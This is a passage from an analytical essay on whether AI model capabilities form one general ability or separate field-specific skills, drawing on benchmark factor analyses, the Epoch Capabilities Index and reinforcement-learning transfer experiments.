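John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that this was the scenario to consider. He added that each new model catches up with people in some areas, but its users are then held back by the areas where it is still weak. At first they are amazed and think general AI has arrived, but after a month or so the model starts to seem stupid. Schulman thinks this cycle could repeat more often than people expect. He notes that a model can write far more code than a person without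 making anyone 100 times more productive.

Simple arithmetic shows why. If a model does a share *p* of a job *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If an engineer spends half the day writing code and a model makes that part 100 times faster, the engineer finishes the whole job only 1.98 times as fast. Even if the model makes coding 1,000 times faster, the overall speedup stays below 2, because the other half of the work takes as long as before.

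But Schulman's bottlenecks do not all support field-by-field training. The weaknesses mentioned in the discussion were poor judgement and an inability to check their own work well enough, which would hurt models in medicine as much as in engineering. If these weaknesses cause most of the bottlenecks, a developer might do better to improve one general skill than to buy environments for a hundred professions.

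### Putting an enormous number of things in distribution

In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, Steve Newman asks how far developers could get by training models on data that covers an enormous number of tasks. He describes the algorithms that train neural networks as very crude compared with the processes behind a child's development. But developers can make up for some of this by using more data and computation than any child has.

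One reply to Millidge's essay describes how this could work as a business. Companies find a valuable skill that their models lack, build training data or environments for it, include these in the next big training run and then repeat the process. According to the reply, the models might automate most jobs within about a decade even if they learn much less efficiently than a human brain. The reply also includes a request for an estimate of what it would cost to build training data or environments for every major job, as companies now do for mathematics and coding.

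A rough estimate of the cost assumes 1,000 occupations, 100 distinct skills in each, and 200 practice tasks per skill, for a total of 20 million tasks. At $1,000 each, near the middle of the range in Barber and Denain's interviews, the tasks would cost $20 billion. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate by Mechanize, an RL environment company, that training uses about $2,400 of computation per task, which would add $48 billion. The total of $68 billion is more than three times OpenAI's projected spending on research computation for 2026, but the richest companies could spread it over several years. If occupations shared enough skills to cut the number of tasks to a fifth, the total would fall to about $14 billion.

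These assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and money may not be the main constraint. One founder told Barber and Denain that the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while producing more tasks. Quality has been a problem even in programming, where software can test the answers. Huxiu notes that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software problems, and that a check of 138 of them found substantial faults in more than half. Tasks in nursing or property management would be harder to grade. Developers would also have to replace tasks when software or laws changed, and no set of occupational tasks would contain facts known only within a single firm.

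The total cost depends most on whether later fields need less training than earlier ones. According to the reply to Millidge, there may be an "escape velocity". After training on enough diverse tasks, models would need less and less preparation for each new one, until a few examples were enough. In the calculation above, every occupation takes 20,000 tasks. If the hundredth occupation took only 2,000 and the five-hundredth only 20, developers could cover the whole economy for a small fraction of the $68 billion. If the five-hundredth still took 20,000, they would have half the work left.

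## Why scores on different tests rise together

When Google released Gemini 3, it published a table in which the model had the best score on 19 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models. Epoch AI says such tables are now common. A new model that beats its rivals at mathematics usually beats them at programming and science questions too. This looks like the result of one general ability, but scores would also rise together if companies were buying training data for every field at once.

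### One scale for models and tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. It currently draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Few models have taken most of them, because developers stop running old tests once they become too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain how to compare models anyway. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and assumed that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

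$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ converts any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose that α is 1 for two benchmarks, and that model X scores 88% on the first and 50% on the second. X is then 2 units above the difficulty of the first and level with the difficulty of the second, so the second is 2 units harder. Model Y has taken only the second benchmark and scored 73%, which puts it 1 unit above X. The formula predicts that Y would score about 95% on the first.

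Ho and colleagues chose all the values together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so they set them by giving WinoGrande, an old test of ambiguous sentences, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. GPT-5 scores about 2.65 on this scale and 150 on the published index, which uses different units.

The formula assumes that one number can describe a model, so the existence of the index is not evidence for a single ability. Ho and colleagues say the assumption is false and that they made it for simplicity. But the formula's predictions were accurate enough to be some evidence for a single ability, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

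*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI, objects that the choice of σ determines what counts as an equal step. σ makes the rise from 50% to 73% equal to the rise from 73% to 88%, but another curve might fit the data just as well. This is a serious problem for using the index to measure how fast AI is improving, but it matters less here because whether tests agree depends mostly on how they rank models. The essay notes that replacing ECI values with ranks changes the overall picture very little.

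### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) shows how many numbers it takes to summarise a table of scores. The table below shows invented scores for four models on three tests. The last two columns are calculated from the three test scores.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Vision | Average | Coding minus the mean of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43 | 32 | 30 | 35 | +12 |
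| B | 37 | 46 | 52 | 45 | −12 |
| C | 47 | 62 | 56 | 55 | −12 |
| D | 73 | 60 | 62 | 65 | +12 |

The average score on each test is 50. Subtracting 50 from all twelve scores, squaring the differences and adding them up gives 1,924, a measure of how much variation there is to explain. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the tests that explains as much of it as possible:

$$w_1 = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \sum_m (w \cdot x_m)^2$$

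where *x* is the list of a model's differences from 50 and *w* is the list of weights. In this table the best weights are equal, so the first component amounts to the average column. It explains 1,500 of the 1,924, or 78%.

The second component explains as much of the remaining variation as possible, which is another 20%. It has a positive weight on coding and negative weights on mathematics and vision, so it corresponds to the last column. Two numbers for each model, its overall level and its relative strength in coding, are therefore enough to reproduce nearly the whole table.

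### The Claude component

In an essay for Epoch AI on correlated scores, Greg Burnham applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the data behind the ECI. Burnham kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled each gap with an estimate based on the five most similar models. The first component explained about half the variation in scores. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, with the twelve largest ranging from 0.19 to 0.30. Random data also has a first principal component, so Burnham ran the same analysis on random tables of the same shape for comparison. The first component of the real data was far larger than those of the random tables, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

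The second component had positive weights on agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task in many steps, such as operating a computer. It had negative weights on tests of video and visual physics and on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics. Burnham showed the weights to a colleague, who said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI.

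Ho and colleagues found the same tendency in the errors of their formula. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on the software problems of SWE-bench Verified than the formula predicted, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images.

Burnham thinks the component reflects Anthropic's priorities. The company had concentrated on agentic coding, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. This suggests that transfer has limits, but the component is small, and it describes models from 2024 and 2025. It also doesn't show how good Claude would have been at mathematics without the training in coding.

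### Deep and contingent worlds

The large first component is compatible with both Burnham's deep world, in which all tasks draw on a single ability, and his contingent world, in which developers have to improve each ability separately.

A simple model shows why. Let the ability of model *m* in field *k* be

$$a_{mk} = s_m + u_{mk}$$

where *s* is the same in every field and *u* is particular to one field. If the *u* terms are independent of *s* and of each other and vary equally, the correlation between any two fields is

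$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s) + \mathrm{Var}(u)}$$

If the variance of *s* is three times that of *u*, the correlation is 0.75. In the deep world, *s* is general ability, but in the contingent world it could be the developer's budget. A company with more money buys more mathematics problems, coding tasks and copies of office software, so its models do better in all three fields even if practice in one never helps in another. The equation is the same either way, so we can't tell from a table of scores which interpretation is right.

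Scores on different tests rise together over time, as they do with more spending. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations for 17 benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories, such as coding and mathematics. A model's rank on one test therefore typically predicted its rank on a test in another category almost as well as its rank on a test in the same category.

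However, Epoch AI warns that these figures depend heavily on which models are in the sample. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models released so far apart differ in almost every ability, so nearly any two tests will rank them the same way. A fairer comparison would use models released at about the same time.

### Removing the effect of time

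Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used scores that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026. The main sample had 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Zhu used factor analysis, which is related to PCA but considers only the variation that tests share. The largest factor explained 74.5% of this shared variation. After Zhu removed the part of each score predictable from the model's release date, the largest factor explained 59.6%. The sample was too small to measure this change precisely, and the plausible range ran from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

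Adjusting for release date can remove too much or too little. If later models have more general ability, the adjustment hides some of it. But two companies that release models in the same week may have very different budgets, and the adjustment doesn't remove the effect of that difference. A general factor that remains after the adjustment is therefore compatible with progress that depends on either general reasoning or domain-specific data.

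Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks that require software tools, and they did not form a separate factor. The average of a model's scores on the other 11 benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in its score on one of these four. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%, but the average did better with another family of prediction methods, which fitted the data less well.

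People who believe in one general ability would expect work skills to be this predictable. But the other 11 benchmarks always included three more work tests, so Zhu did not measure how well academic tests alone predict work. By July 2026, developers had also been buying training tasks for office work for some time.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asked whether the general factor had changed over the years. For 19 models with scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, the first component explained 90% of the variation, or 77% after removing the upward trend over time. When models were grouped by release date, it explained 92% for those from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% for those from April to September 2024. For the period after that, when reasoning models arrived, only four models had scores on a smaller set of four tests. The first component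 explained 64% of the variation in their scores, down from 80% on the same four tests in the previous period.

Krakauer attributes the decline to specialisation. Companies had relied on training larger models on more text, but began to add training for code, long chains of reasoning and the use of tools. Supporters of the contingent view would expect the general factor to weaken as training became more targeted. But the five-test analysis included only seven models in each of the first two periods, and Krakauer could not confirm a second factor in any period. Another possible cause is that the tests were becoming too easy. Once nearly every model scores above 90%, small errors account for much of the difference between them, and correlations fall even if the models' abilities are as closely linked as before.

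Krakauer also subtracted the general factor. Seven of the ten correlations between tests became negative, which Krakauer reads as a sign that models gain some skills at the expense of others. But the subtraction itself produces much of this pattern. In the invented table, any model that is above its own average in coding must be below it in something else. With five tests of equal weight and similar variation, the remaining correlations must average −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The two correlations that stayed clearly positive, between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and between school arithmetic and coding, are more informative.

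Model size is another possible explanation for the general factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for a model's number of parameters. Zhu reports that the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once Kearns allowed for size. But this doesn't settle the matter either, because a larger model might have more general ability or just room for more separate skills.

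### One factor or three?

Two early studies came to different conclusions about how many abilities language models have. One of them, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 when people take a range of cognitive tests. A general factor explained 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people, though Ilić and Gignac also needed a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. They left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or expertise that models acquire in training.

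*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) examined 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. It identified three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text. If a single general ability determined every score, one type of training could not improve reasoning while making text prediction worse.

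However, Burnell and colleagues concede that their statistical model fitted the data poorly, as they expected with so few AI models. It is also unsurprising that a language model becomes worse at predicting ordinary web pages after a developer trains it to answer questions.

The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement. Four of Burnell and colleagues' tasks measured text prediction directly, and these dominated the language-modelling factor. All of Ilić and Gignac's tests had right and wrong answers, so their analysis could not have found a text-prediction factor even if one existed among the models they sampled.

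### How the choice of tests shapes the result

The ADeLe Team, researchers who promote a different way to measure AI, argue that factor analysis works for people because human abilities have a fairly stable structure and psychologists spent decades assembling varied tests. AI meets neither condition, because developers replace models every few months and the usual benchmarks lean heavily towards mathematics and reasoning.

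Factor analysis also relies entirely on differences between test-takers. If every model in a sample can write grammatical English, that skill explains none of the variation and no factor for it appears. The same is true of a skill that no model has. So finding one factor does not mean that models have only one ability.

A model's average depends on the mix of tests, as the invented table shows. Model B has a higher average than model A, 45 to 35. If the table had seven coding tests with the same scores as the current one, A would average 40.3 and B 39.7, although neither model had changed. The essay on the lack of a good y-axis complains that when researchers add many difficult coding benchmarks to the ECI, the meaning of "general capability" moves towards coding.

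*AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six areas of creativity, and a single factor explained 81.5% of the variation in scores. The figure was still 76.8% after the researchers removed the effect of reasoning ability. Someone who had only these tests might conclude that models differ mainly in creativity. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten common benchmarks. It treats this as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

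Adding people to the sample makes a single scale harder to justify. Most people solve simple visual puzzles almost perfectly and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single score for each person or model can't rank them correctly on both tests, so researchers have built a version of the ECI with four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. This version includes groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, and predicts missing scores better than a one-axis version.

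But only 6% of the possible scores were available for this version, and at first repeated runs of the analysis produced different axes. The results stabilized only after the researchers assumed that experts do at least as well as average people at everything and that new models in a family usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. These results are good evidence that there is more than one dimension, but not that there are exactly four.

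The ADeLe Team instead chose the abilities in advance. They rated each question by how much it demands of 18 abilities, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences, and built a profile of each model from its successes and failures. They then used the profiles to predict results on kinds of task left out of the analysis. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, they predicted a higher chance of success on the first 73 to 85% of the time, depending on the model. The profiles describe a model's abilities in more detail, but they don't show whether a developer could have raised one of the 18 abilities without separate work on the others.

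### An unusual benchmark

Burnham proposes a test that could distinguish the two worlds. Researchers would measure an unusual skill that no developer has trained models on, and check whether the scores follow the general dimension. For example, they could invent a notation for dance steps and ask models to find mistakes in a written dance. Models with a high ECI should do best in the deep world, but a high ECI should help little in the contingent world, because no developer has trained models on dance notation.

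People who don't know a model's training data can't be sure that even a new notation is unfamiliar to it, because the notation might resemble a programming language closely enough for training on code to help. Models might also differ in how well they follow long instructions, which would produce a correlation between test scores even if the tests had no deeper ability in common.

Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them. If researchers publicise the surprising failures and forget the tests where models ranked as usual, the published benchmarks will make AI look less general than it is.

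The models should also come from about the same time and have similar training budgets, or the old explanations for correlated scores will apply again, and this leaves a small sample. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.86. With 40 models, the range narrows to between 0.2 and 0.7, but there are rarely 40 comparable models at one time. Waiting for more models doesn't help, because once a benchmark becomes well known, developers can train on similar tasks and it stops being unusual.

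Researchers who train their own models avoid the worst of these problems because they know what each model was trained on and can add data from one field while keeping everything else the same.

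## Whether training on mathematics and code improves reasoning elsewhere

Most researchers who measure transfer use the same experiment. They test a model with public weights in several fields, such as mathematics, programming and logic. They then train a copy by RL on questions from one field only and run all the tests again. They repeat this with a fresh copy for each field, changing only the training questions, and usually train one more copy on a mixture of all the fields.

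The results form a grid with one row for each training field and one column for each test. In Burnham's deep world, practice in any field would raise all the scores by similar amounts, while in the contingent world it would raise only the score in that field. The copy trained on a mix of fields shows whether the fields interfere with each other. The studies below cover models that give one answer to one question, not agents that act over many steps in a simulated environment.

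### Mathematics gains from almost everything

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They used 3,000 questions from each of six fields: mathematics, code, science, logic, tables, and simulation (predicting a program's output without running it). Scores in mathematics, code and science rose after training in other fields, but scores in logic, simulation and tables rose substantially only after training in the same field. In mathematics and code, training in other fields helped mostly on the easier tests and much less on AIME, a demanding American school competition.

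Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found a similar imbalance when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on 5,000 questions each from mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. Training on mathematics raised the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 26 percentage points. Training on logic raised it by 24 points, 94% of the gain from mathematics, while science raised it by 21 and puzzles by 18.

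Transfer from mathematics to logic was much weaker. The logic test used knights-and-knaves problems, in which some islanders always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver must work out who is who. Training on these problems raised the model's score from 21% to 98%, while training on mathematics raised it only to 30%.

Training in one field can also make a model worse in another. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 general mathematics problems raised its average puzzle score from 9% to 24% but lowered its average coding score from 67% to 61%. Training it on the number puzzle Countdown instead lowered its coding score to 30%. Training it on code lowered its average mathematics score from 22% to 19%.

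Mixed training avoids much of this damage. In the study by Cheng, Hao and colleagues, a model trained on all six fields did about as well in each as a model trained on that field alone, and sometimes better. Yang and colleagues found that a model trained on a mixture scored 80% in mathematics, 40% in science and 95% in logic, compared with 83%, 38% and 88% for models trained on each field separately. When they trained on one field after another, a model that learned science before mathematics lost 13 points in science, while the opposite order gained 2.5 points over science training alone. In the study by Li and colleagues, a mixture of mathematics, code and puzzles gave the best overall average, but averaged 50% on puzzles, compared with 62% after training on puzzles alone. One model can therefore cover several fields, but a developer still needs questions from each.

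### Law, medicine and finance

Most of these studies test only fields with short, checkable answers. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also tested law, medicine, finance and fact-checking. It compared 18 open models trained by RL with the same models before that training. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the fields they had trained on and lost 3.2 points in others, but results varied widely. One 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30 points on coding and lost 23 elsewhere, while a 14-billion-parameter model in the same series gained about 25 points both on coding and elsewhere. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11 points in mathematics and 6 in code, but their scores in the knowledge-heavy fields fell slightly.

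Because developers had trained these 18 models in different ways, Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 questions from one area. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. The copy trained on knowledge-heavy questions got better at mathematics and worse at knowledge-heavy questions.

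Hu and colleagues suggest that loosely structured reasoning, such as interpreting a contract, requires the skills used in mathematics as well as others that mathematics does not require. A simpler explanation is that mathematics scores tend to rise whatever field a model is trained on. When the researchers repeated the mathematics training with a Llama model, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 in other fields, so training on mathematics may also improve reasoning elsewhere slightly.

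### Puzzles that a program generates

Training data may contain the questions in a well-known test. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) introduced a library of more than 100 programs that avoid this problem by generating new questions, in areas from algebra to games. After training on algorithmic tasks, which involve following or finding a procedure, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score rose from 24% to 53% on algebra and from 1% to 23% on geometry. Training on logic raised scores on graph problems by 9 points, but training on algebra slightly lowered scores on ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles written out as text.

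In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) later used the same library to test a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. They mainly studied training on games, but for comparison they trained one copy of the model on 100 mathematics problems and another on 100 coding problems. On 3,100 generated questions, accuracy rose from 56.0% to 62.3% after the mathematics training and to 59.0% after the coding training. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference between mathematics and code may partly reflect chance.

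The table gives changes in percentage points. A dash means that there was no matching run.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Change | Change after training on the tested field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Logic | Mathematics | +24 | +26 |
| Yang and colleagues | Mathematics | Science | +9 | +27 |
| Yang and colleagues | Mathematics | Logic | +9 | +77 |
| Li and colleagues | Mathematics (two sets) | Puzzles | +13 | +53 |
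| Li and colleagues | Mathematics (two sets) | Code | −3 | +6 |
| Li and colleagues | Code | Mathematics | −3 | +25 |
| Hu and colleagues | Mathematics | Law, medicine, finance | Fall | Fall |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Algorithms | Algebra | +29 | – |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | Mathematics | Generated puzzles | +6 | – |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | Code | Generated puzzles | +3 | – |

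### Abilities that pretraining had already supplied

Cheng, Hao and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both suspect that these results are due to pretraining, rather than to logic teaching a model something useful for mathematics. Qwen models are trained on a great deal of mathematics before RL begins, so further training of almost any kind may bring out what they learned in pretraining, and some of the apparent transfer would then be recall. Pretraining data probably contains far fewer knights-and-knaves problems, so training in another field has less to bring out.

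Experiments with meaningless rewards support this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points on MATH-500 when researchers rewarded correct answers and 21.4 points when they gave rewards at random. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so they cannot teach a model mathematics and can only strengthen what it already does. If they can produce almost three-quarters of the normal gain, a similar gain after training on logic is weak evidence that the model learned anything from logic.

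Researchers disagree about how random rewards help. One proposal is that clipping, which limits how far a single update can change a model, may favour the model's existing behaviour. Another is that strong models give fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. A third is that the model has memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025, and that Llama models improved little or got worse.

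Memorised answers cannot be the whole explanation, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems to test published copies of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in its training. Early in pretraining, even correct rewards barely helped. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones still had little effect. Random rewards began to produce large gains only at mid-training, a stage that follows pretraining on general text and uses carefully selected material, some of it aimed at particular tasks.

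Mao and colleagues compared a version of a model from the end of pretraining with a later version that had received another 5 billion tokens of mid-training, only about 0.1% more text in total. They trained both on the same saved answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later version, it gained an average of 13.7 points and the earlier version gained 2.9. Results varied widely between runs. One run of the later version, trained on the earlier version's answers, went from 13.5% to 80%, although the average gain across runs of this kind was only 4.5 points.

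This evidence doesn't fully support either side. If a model is recalling the answers to particular test questions, its improvement shows no general reasoning. If it is recalling a method and applying it to new questions, it has a useful ability that a developer can bring out without collecting more examples in that field. But the developer may have supplied that ability earlier by training the model on mathematical data. The RL experiments would then show that a model can get field-specific data before RL, not that it can do without it.

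### Training without answers to check

Reinforcement learning from human feedback can also improve a model's mathematics. It uses a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which responses people prefer. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 mathematics problems with an answer checker and another on 5,000 ordinary chat requests with a reward model. On MATH-500, the untrained model scored 71.6%, the mathematics copy 79.8% and the chat copy 79.2%. On HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, the same three models scored 58.5%, 82.9% and 82.3%, although the mathematics set contained almost no programming.

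The copy trained on mathematics did much worse on conversation than the copy trained on chat. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's responses with those of a reference model, was 30%, compared with 61% for the chat copy. As before, training on chat improved mathematics and code, but training on mathematics helped conversation much less. Yin and colleagues point out that the reward model may recognise good mathematical reasoning. The chat training may therefore have included some information about correctness.

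A model can get better at hard mathematics without training on more mathematics problems. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) took an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters and trained it further only on puzzles, first by imitation and then by RL. On a hard mathematics test, the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. This transfer is impressive, but the model had already learned mathematics in its earlier training, so the puzzles may have made it better at searching through methods it knew.

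### Why the same training helps one model and harms another

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on 47,000 mathematics examples improved Qwen3-14B at other reasoning tasks and did not harm its general abilities. Training models to imitate written solutions often made them worse at tasks that do not involve reasoning. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on mathematics problems from the same collection. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many tests in other fields one improved while the other got worse.

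Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain this by separating the choice of a strategy from the work of carrying it out. In their model, the probability of choosing strategy *z* for a new question *x*′ after training is

$$\pi_t(z\mid x') \propto \pi_0(z\mid x')\prod_i\left[\frac{\pi_t(z\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z\mid x_i)}\right]^{c(x',x_i)}$$

Here π₀ and π<sub>*t*</sub> are the probabilities before and after training, the *x*<sub>*i*</sub> are the training questions, and *c* measures the similarity between the model's internal representations of the new question and each training question.

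Suppose a model uses algebra half the time and exhaustive search half the time. Training on one question raises its use of algebra on that question to 90%, which multiplies the odds of choosing algebra by 9. On a new question with *c* = 0.5, the odds are multiplied by √9, or 3, so the model uses algebra 75% of the time. This helps if algebra works on the new question, but if only exhaustive search works, the model's chance of choosing a suitable strategy falls from 50% to 25%. Training therefore has a larger effect on more similar fields, but the effect may be harmful.

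Qwen's actual answers fit this account fairly well. After RL, the average number of different strategies per question in samples of its answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in 16 answers from the original model. Some of these strategies may have been new, but 16 answers could easily miss one that the original model used rarely.

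If transfer depends this much on the model and the training field, developers have reason to measure it during training. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) proposes choosing the next field to train on partly by estimating whether a training step in it would also help the others. This could reduce the data each field needs, but only for fields where the developer already has some questions.

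### Learning the answer format

A grading program usually looks for the answer in a particular place, such as inside a box or between two tags. A model that solves a problem but puts the answer somewhere else gets no credit. Its score is roughly

$$\text{score} = r \times q$$

where *r* is the share of responses in which the program can find an answer, and *q* is the share of those answers that are right. If *r* is 25% and *q* is 40%, the score is 10%. Training that raises *r* to 50% doubles the score even if the model reasons exactly as well as before. Almost any RL with an automatic checker teaches a model to present answers clearly, so this improvement can easily look like transfer.

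Learning to give answers in a form the grading program could read probably explains much of the improvement on GPQA, a science test, in the study by Yang and colleagues. GPQA is multiple choice with four options, so guessing should score about 25%. Before training on mathematics, the model scored around 10%, which suggests that many of its responses contained no answer the program could read. After the training it scored 20%, still worse than guessing.

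Yang and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base at about 40% on MATH-500, and at 58 to 66% after training, depending on the field it was trained in. Yin and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 71.6% on the same test. Differences in prompts and other settings therefore changed the score by more than most of the apparent gains from training.

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, come closer to separating better reasoning from better answer formatting. They trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples to false theorems, first by imitation and then by RL. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 55% after imitation, largely because it had learned to follow the answer template, and then to 65% after RL. On the school-level word problems of GSM8K, the original model already formatted its answers correctly, and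 it scored 83% before training, 82% after imitation and 88% after RL. The 5-point gain on GSM8K is a better measure of improved reasoning than the 52-point gain on MATH-500, although GSM8K is also an easier test.

Li and colleagues' puzzle scores show a similar problem. On Zebra puzzles, in which a solver uses clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house, the original Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.3%. It reached about 21% after training on mathematics and 31% after training on code. But the version that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions scored 31.5% without any of this RL, and training it on mathematics lowered its score slightly. The apparent transfer probably came mostly from the original model learning to follow the instructions.

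Changing the text around a question can have just as large an effect. One model trained by Li and colleagues scored 73% on MATH-500 with the prompt format used in its training and 2% with another common format. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) finds that the official chat format greatly lowers the scores of untrained Qwen models, so studies that use it probably underestimate those models' starting performance. The format can also hide transfer. Li and colleagues found that training on code gave the base model rigid habits that made its answers to other questions hard to extract.

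Long answers cause a related problem. In the experiments by Creus Castanyer and colleagues, the untrained model reached the length limit before finishing 23% of its responses. Training on mathematics or code made this less common, so some of the gains on generated puzzles may come from finishing more answers within the limit.

Still, format does not explain everything. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained each model until its scores stopped rising, to get past the early phase of mainly learning to follow instructions, and still found the same imbalance between fields. Yin and colleagues sorted the MATH-500 errors by cause and found format errors in only 1.8% of the untrained model's responses, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0% after training on chat. This improvement appears to be real, though it is much smaller than the gains of 20 points or more in some of the other studies.

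### From small open models to frontier models

The largest model in these experiments has 32 billion parameters, and several have 4 billion or fewer. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found very similar patterns at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more in the fields they had practised, but these gains transferred no better to other fields. These comparisons provide no evidence that size alone makes the gains from RL general, but the models tested were much less capable than the best ones.

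Differences in pretraining could matter more than size. If RL mostly brings out abilities that a model already has, its gains should transfer to more fields in a model with broader pretraining. Qwen2.5 may need logic puzzles in its RL data to improve at them, while a frontier model may not if its developer included millions of them in earlier stages. Looking only at the RL stage would then suggest strong transfer to logic, even though the result depended on earlier logic data. The same reasoning suggests that little would transfer to a profession whose methods rarely appear in writing.

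These studies also used much less RL than frontier companies do, with between 100 and about 50,000 questions per field and runs that lasted days at most. Hu and colleagues found that the gap between fields the model had trained on and those it hadn't widened during training and then levelled off, so a short run may overstate transfer. But frontier companies train on many fields at once, and results from the mixed models suggest that this protects a model from the worst losses. We can't separate these effects by looking at the breadth of a finished frontier model while its training data remains secret.

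Averaging these studies would not give a reliable estimate either. Most of them use Qwen models, which respond unusually well to mathematics training, and the opposite results for Qwen and Gemma show that even the direction of transfer can depend on the starting model. A frontier company could measure transfer in its own model by training copies with one field left out, comparing them with copies trained on random rewards, and checking how many answers the grading program could read.

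## Whether training on many varied environments produces general agents

The third view is that enough varied training would make models general. Barnett and colleagues, whose company Mechanize sells RL environments, argue in a 2025 essay that RL has produced narrow skills because models have practised in too few environments. They argue that training on thousands of varied environments would produce general abilities, as large-scale training on text did with GPT-3.

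### Ten thousand years of practice

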